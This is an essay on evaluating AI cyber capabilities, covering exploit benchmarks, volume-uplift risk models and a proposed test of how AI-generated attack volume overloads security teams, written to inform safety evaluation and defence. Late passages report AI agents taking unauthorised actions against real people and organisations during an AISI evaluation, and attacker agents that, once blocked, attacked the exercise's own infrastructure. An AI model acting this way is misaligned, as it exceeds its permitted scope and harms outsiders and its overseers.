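Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

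Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into two attacks. One could take over a computer when the browser opened a file, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence of new ability, and it fits the definition of Critical well, but it is much weaker evidence about volume. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of attempts, the cost in dollars or any penalty for setting off alerts. It also doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the model, and a well-protected browser doesn't necessarily have a security team behind it.

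The cost matters because it limits how many exploits an attacker can produce. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber emergency team, gives approximate figures for the V8 test. Astra's success rate peaked at nearly 40% with about 75,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sol reached around 12% with nearly 140,000. If these are averages for each attempt, the results work out as follows:

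| Model | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 75,000 | about 190,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 140,000 | about 1.2 million |

The success rate is a little over three times as high, and each success takes about a sixth as many tokens. At the same price per token, an attacker with a fixed budget could therefore produce about six times as many working exploits. Astra's results came from a version with special access for security work, so an ordinary customer would get less help.

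An average success rate also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. Suppose Astra can always exploit eight of the 20 flaws and never the other 12. Its success rate is 40% however often it tries. If it instead has a 40% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, five independent attempts at each flaw would exploit about 92% of them. A test that allowed one attempt per flaw would give the same score on average in both cases, but Astra would be far more useful in the second case to an attacker who can keep trying.

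### Which stages AI makes cheaper

A capture-the-flag puzzle covers only part of an attack. An attacker also has to choose and study a target before breaking in, then steal something and profit from it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that existing tests usually don't cover all these phases systematically and often give defenders little they can act on.

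The framework starts from records of AI misuse, including reports by Google's own threat researchers. It organises the evaluation around the Cyberattack Chain, a list of the usual stages of an attack, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The results are meant to show which parts of an attack AI could help with and which threats existing tests miss. Defenders can also use them to imitate an attacker who has AI.

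The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, methods, stages and likely damage, and to look for bottlenecks where AI would help most.

A bottleneck matters so much because it limits the effect of every other improvement. Suppose a fraudster has to write to 100 people to find ten who reply, and one of those ten pays. Researching and writing to each person takes about seven minutes, each conversation takes an hour, and moving the victim's money takes five hours:

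| Hours of work for each theft | Without AI | AI researches and writes | AI also holds the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and write to 100 people | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Correspond with ten people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Move one victim's money | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Thefts in a 40-hour week | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |

Automating the emails alone less than doubles the number of thefts, because the fraudster still has to hold the conversations. Automating the conversations as well raises the number more than fivefold. After that, a better writing model would increase thefts only if it persuaded more people to pay, because the fraudster spends all the remaining time moving money.

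The number of emails grows in step with the thefts, from about 150 a week to 800. An email provider's filters could easily handle that increase, but a bank's fraud investigators might not be able to cope with five times as many disputed payments.

The model does not need to find a software flaw in this example, so a test of hacking alone would miss the whole increase. Testing only the quality of the emails would overestimate the effect of the first step. Measuring the time or money saved at each stage gives a better estimate, but it covers only the attacker's output and not how much the defender can handle.

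### The case for measuring ability

Basing thresholds on ability makes sense because a few rare attacks may cause the worst harm. One attack that cost $10 billion would do as much damage as 200,000 ransom payments of $50,000 each. OpenAI argues that new kinds of cyber operation generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Defenders have no practice against them and may not know what to look for.

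Developers can also measure a model's ability before release. If a model can take over a well-protected browser in a laboratory, it can probably do so elsewhere. But the number of attacks depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how many criminals use the model, how much it costs and whether a rival sells something similar. A forecast of volume could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so a company that relied on such forecasts could justify almost any release decision.

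Developers may be able to deal with volume after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. But it may be too late to withdraw a model after somebody has used it to attack a power grid.

OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky, and its monitoring can look at several conversations together. This should help it catch high-volume misuse, because 10,000 payment reminders are more suspicious than one. When Google decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers how widely it will release the model and how often people have misused similar ones. But it makes this assessment only for models that have already reached a risk threshold.

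Monitoring works less well when an attacker splits the work between AI services. The FortiGate attacker used more than one commercial service, so each company could see only its own part of the activity. Fraud victims who don't realise that AI was involved won't complain to the developer. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### Low scores and many attacks

A model can stay below every threshold and still multiply routine attacks. The small models that wrote phishing emails in the German university trial nearly demonstrate this. Writing the emails did not require finding a flaw or breaking into a protected system, so a poor score on hacking puzzles would not have indicated how well the models could do it.

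A change in a model's price can change the number of attacks without changing the model's score on a capability test, because its capabilities stay the same. If a developer halves the price, a criminal whose main expense is the model can make twice as many attempts for the same money.

OpenAI publicly describes a broader danger than it tests for. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warns of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity. The only evidence on speed and economics in *Path to Astra* is the number of tokens the model used.

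Google's framework recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly on the assumption that automated defence and "social adaptation" would limit the damage if someone stole the model. That assumption is reasonable for a large email provider, but less convincing for curl's maintainers, who had to stop accepting reports for a month, or for small firms that take weeks to install an update.

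Developers could keep their existing tests and strict thresholds for rare and severe attacks, and also estimate how many more routine attacks a model would make possible (its volume uplift). This estimate would be less certain, so it would be better suited to setting rate limits, prices and monitoring than to deciding whether to halt development.

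## Designing a test that measures defender load

Researchers have estimated volume uplift for several kinds of cyber attack, mostly from the judgement of experts and language models. Those estimates don't account for how many attacks a defender can examine. A test could measure this by sending more and more AI-generated attacks to one team and recording when it starts to miss serious incidents.

### From benchmark scores to numbers of attacks

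Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. In each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

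number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the baseline without AI is ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed and cost the victim roughly $800,000 each, for a total of about $102 million a year. The attacker has to complete every step from getting in to encrypting the files, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step.

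To estimate what AI would change, the researchers used tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from bug bounty programs. Nine security experts answered questions such as how many attempts a group would make in a year if it had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

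This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an account of the project by the research organisation SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

To combine the experts' answers, a simulation picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produced a range of results, which can be very wide. The researchers also had Claude estimate the small-firm ransomware scenario, for comparison with the human experts. With the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year.

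### Where volume rises and where it falls

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as

(attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) / (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI).

For the best AI of late 2025, their models suggest these changes, among others:

| Scenario | Attacker | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | One amateur | One of the two largest increases |
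| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | One of the two largest increases |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | More attackers |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten professionals | Little increase in attackers |
| Espionage against weapons makers | A leading state | A fall |

The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, Claude's most likely values are about 12 groups making 215 attempts each, a volume uplift of 1.3. The same calculation gives 2.2 for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The researchers instead compare averages, which can give a different ratio because the distributions are skewed. The estimate for the number of groups ranges from about four to 58.

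Claude explained the fall in espionage by saying that current AI tools would hinder a highly skilled group. But part of the fall probably comes from how Claude handled uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a group makes ten attempts a year without AI and a 10% chance that it makes 100. The average is 19. If Claude then estimates 12 attempts with AI and ignores the small chance of a much higher number, volume appears to fall by more than a third, even though the most likely number has risen.

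Claude was also least reliable on the quantities that make up volume uplift. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker were both 70% lower than the experts', its volume uplift would be 9% of theirs.

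The human experts disagreed too. Some expected AI to take over the slowest technical work, which would leave time for many more attacks. Others thought groups would hold back to avoid attention, or that newcomers would still struggle to join a ransomware operation. One such operation, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A test of a model's hacking ability can't settle questions like these.

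The estimates for "the best AI" are also out of date. By May 2026, the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of the cyber tests used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably a better guide to current models.

### What volume uplift leaves out

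Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and leads each one to make five times as many attempts. Volume uplift is then 10. A team that can examine three times its old load leaves 70% of the attacks unexamined, even though the success rate per attempt in a laboratory test has not risen.

If attacks increase tenfold, harm could rise by much more than that. Suppose a team faces 100 attacks a day and examines them all. One in ten would succeed if unexamined, and examination stops 90% of those, so one attack a day gets through. If attacks rise to 1,000 a day and the team can examine only 300, three of those get through, along with 70 of the other 700. Harm is then 73 times as high, but a risk model that kept the chance of success at 1% would predict only a tenfold increase.

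Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how defenders respond. Their simulation also treats the factors as independent, so a rise in attempts can't lower the share that defenders catch. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders who lost too much money would improve their defences. The project's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static.

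Volume uplift can also exaggerate the load on defenders when most of their alerts are already false. An "attempt" can mean an attack on one target or a campaign of several thousand emails, and the two make very different demands on a defender.

### A proposed load test

The following test is a proposal, though researchers have tried several of its parts. It needs a fixed team of, say, six analysts who defend an isolated copy of a company's network, with their usual tools and a realistic amount of harmless traffic. The evaluators would then:

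1. Measure the team's capacity by sending it a few alerts at a time and recording how long it takes to judge them properly.
2. Have an AI model generate routine attacks until the load reaches half the team's capacity, then one, one and a half, two and four times its capacity. The order should be random, so that practice and tiredness don't distort the comparison.
3. Mix in the same number of known serious incidents at every load, such as an intruder copying the customer database. These should be equally hard to recognise each time.
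4. Plot the share of serious incidents that the team catches in time against the load.

If the line stays flat, the team is coping. If it falls as the load approaches or passes the team's capacity, the team is saturated. Repeating the test with the same number of attacks from an ordinary script would show whether the AI's attacks are also harder to dismiss.

Ten serious incidents at each load would be too few, because a single miss would change the result by ten percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a 90% catch rate from a 70% one takes about 60. At one incident an hour, five loads would take 300 hours, or nearly 38 eight-hour shifts, though evaluators could divide the shifts between several similar teams. More frequent incidents would shorten the test, but people notice common targets more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate the team's catch rate.

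Evaluators would not need to repeat all this for every new model. Once they know how a team performs under different loads, they can measure how much load a new model creates for a given sum of money. Four measures would be useful:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Cost per distinct attempt | Total cost of the attacks, divided by the number that need a separate decision |
| Defender minutes per item | Time people spend judging items, divided by the number of items they judge |
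| Valid share | Real attacks as a share of all flagged items |
| Serious incidents missed | Share not caught in time, with the reason for each miss |

Suppose a model writes 1,000 phishing emails for $30. If a filter can sort them into 50 groups of near-copies, and each group needs only one decision, the attacker spends 60 cents per decision instead of 3 cents. If each decision takes an analyst ten minutes, an attacker could fill six analysts' eight-hour day for about $173. If software can settle every email without a person, no amount of spending would overload the analysts.

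Defenders can miss an attack because they are overloaded, because it was hard to recognise, or because it raised no alert, so evaluators need to know the reason for each miss. When AISI had AI agents attack a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity.

The network also has to be properly sealed off from the internet. AISI reports that during an evaluation it ran in July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

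### Which parts researchers have tried

The closest precedent is *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which measures analysts' performance by injecting synthetic attacks into a security operations center. The paper compared two configurations that differed only in the number of false alerts. Its hypothesis was that analysts with fewer false alerts would identify attacks more accurately but would not investigate them any better. A load test would measure performance at many levels of false alerts instead of two.

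Many airports test screeners during real work with software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags. They use the results to find screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the images sometimes look unrealistic. Planted incidents in a SOC could have the same weakness. An analyst who noticed that they all came from one machine would catch every one, however heavy the load.

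Researchers also have cheap platforms to build on. *Cry Wolf* (2020) provides an open-source web application for experiments on analysts, with a set of real and false alerts from a university's network. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated SOC with a continuous stream of synthetic events, which the researchers tried in university classes. Their survey of 50 students measured learning and confidence, not performance under load, but such a platform could be adapted to send events faster.

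### Live exercises with AI on both sides

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest, student teams defend networks against experienced human attackers. Anthropic has entered AI teams as defenders. At a qualifying round in February 2025, Claude came 10th out of 28, but according to Anthropic, the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. The ranking therefore compares teams that faced different loads.

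Attackers also used AI agents at a regional final in March 2026. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) is an account by one of the attackers, who had built an AI attack tool. Four of the eight student attackers used the tool. Qweary calls the difference in output between users and non-users immense but gives no scores for either group.

Qweary used to report five to ten successful findings at an event, and reported more than 30 on the first day of this one. The network was also larger than at earlier events that year, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The scorers' leader told the attackers to submit only new, creative or particularly important findings after the first day, apparently because the scorers had run short of capacity to judge them.

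An all-AI team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine defending teams. Qweary believes the team answered more of the contest's business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The AI team also began shutting down its own services after the attackers sent it a misleading message.

An AI team with up to 32 agents came seventh of 11 at the national final in April, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, Qweary (2026) was struck by how many attacks two copies of the tool could deliver. Neither contest varied the number of attacks while keeping everything else the same, so neither shows the load at which a team begins to fail.

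*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes more controlled exercises, with AI attackers against an AI defender. In one comparison, the attackers compromised 11 machines with or without the defender, which detected the attack but failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. In another scenario, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. Some attackers, once blocked, attacked the infrastructure that ran the exercise, which is another reason to isolate a load test carefully.

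### Open-weight models and AI defenders

A developer might object that criminals can already produce all the attacks they want with open-weight models that anyone can download. In that case, the baseline for a release decision should be the best model already available, not the world without AI that Murray and colleagues used. If a distinct attempt costs 60 cents with an open-weight model and 50 cents with the new one, the same budget buys only 20% more attempts. If the new model cuts the cost to six cents, it buys ten times as many.

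The objection is therefore a good reason to test both models. The results may show that holding back the new one would achieve little, but defenders would still benefit from knowing how much load they can take, wherever the attacks come from. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to run the test before release, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards.

Defenders can also use the new model, which may raise their capacity, so evaluators should run the test twice, once with the team's existing tools and once with help from the new model. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which an AI assistant called CyberAlly worked with human defenders in a simulated attack.

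Estimating how much AI would help defenders is harder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether AI models could find the exact times of malicious events among 75,000 to 135,000 log records. SecurityBrief reported that frontier models in spring 2026 fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Newer models may do much better, and a model that can't replace an analyst may still save one a lot of time. But testing defenders without AI help would remain relevant to the many organisations that adopt new tools slowly. Murray and colleagues left out new defences partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

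### Which team to test

The test's result will depend heavily on the defending team. At the national final, the attackers planted the same malware in every team's network. When they activated it, only one team's services stayed up, because that team had already found and removed the malware. A developer could make a model look safe by testing it against a team like that one.

Evaluators could reduce this problem by having someone other than the developer choose a few reference teams, then using the same teams for every model. These might include a large company's security operations center, the two people who run a small firm's computers, and volunteer maintainers, who would judge vulnerability reports instead of alerts. The results would be more useful for comparing models than for predicting a country's losses.

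Expressing load as a percentage of each team's capacity would also help. If several teams start to miss serious incidents at about 90% of capacity, other organisations could use that figure as a rough warning. If one team copes at 200% because it sorts its alerts well, better triage may be more useful than extra staff.

### Evidence from real use

Some would rather measure what criminals do with a model after its release. In *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the research organisation GovAI suggests looking for AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the labour market for fraud.

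Such indicators reflect the choices of real criminals, which a laboratory can't reproduce, but they appear only after the misuse has begun. They can show that attackers are using AI without showing how many attacks it has added, and they may not reveal which model the attackers used.

A developer could use both methods. Before release, it could estimate how many attacks a given budget would buy and at what point each reference team would start missing serious ones. After release, it could compare those estimates with what real defenders report. When SaferAI described its project, it had not yet checked its models against real incidents but planned to. If a load test predicted that volunteer maintainers would start missing serious flaws at 100 reports a month, but a real project handled 200 without missing any, the evaluators would need to correct their estimate of either the team's capacity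 or the time each report takes.
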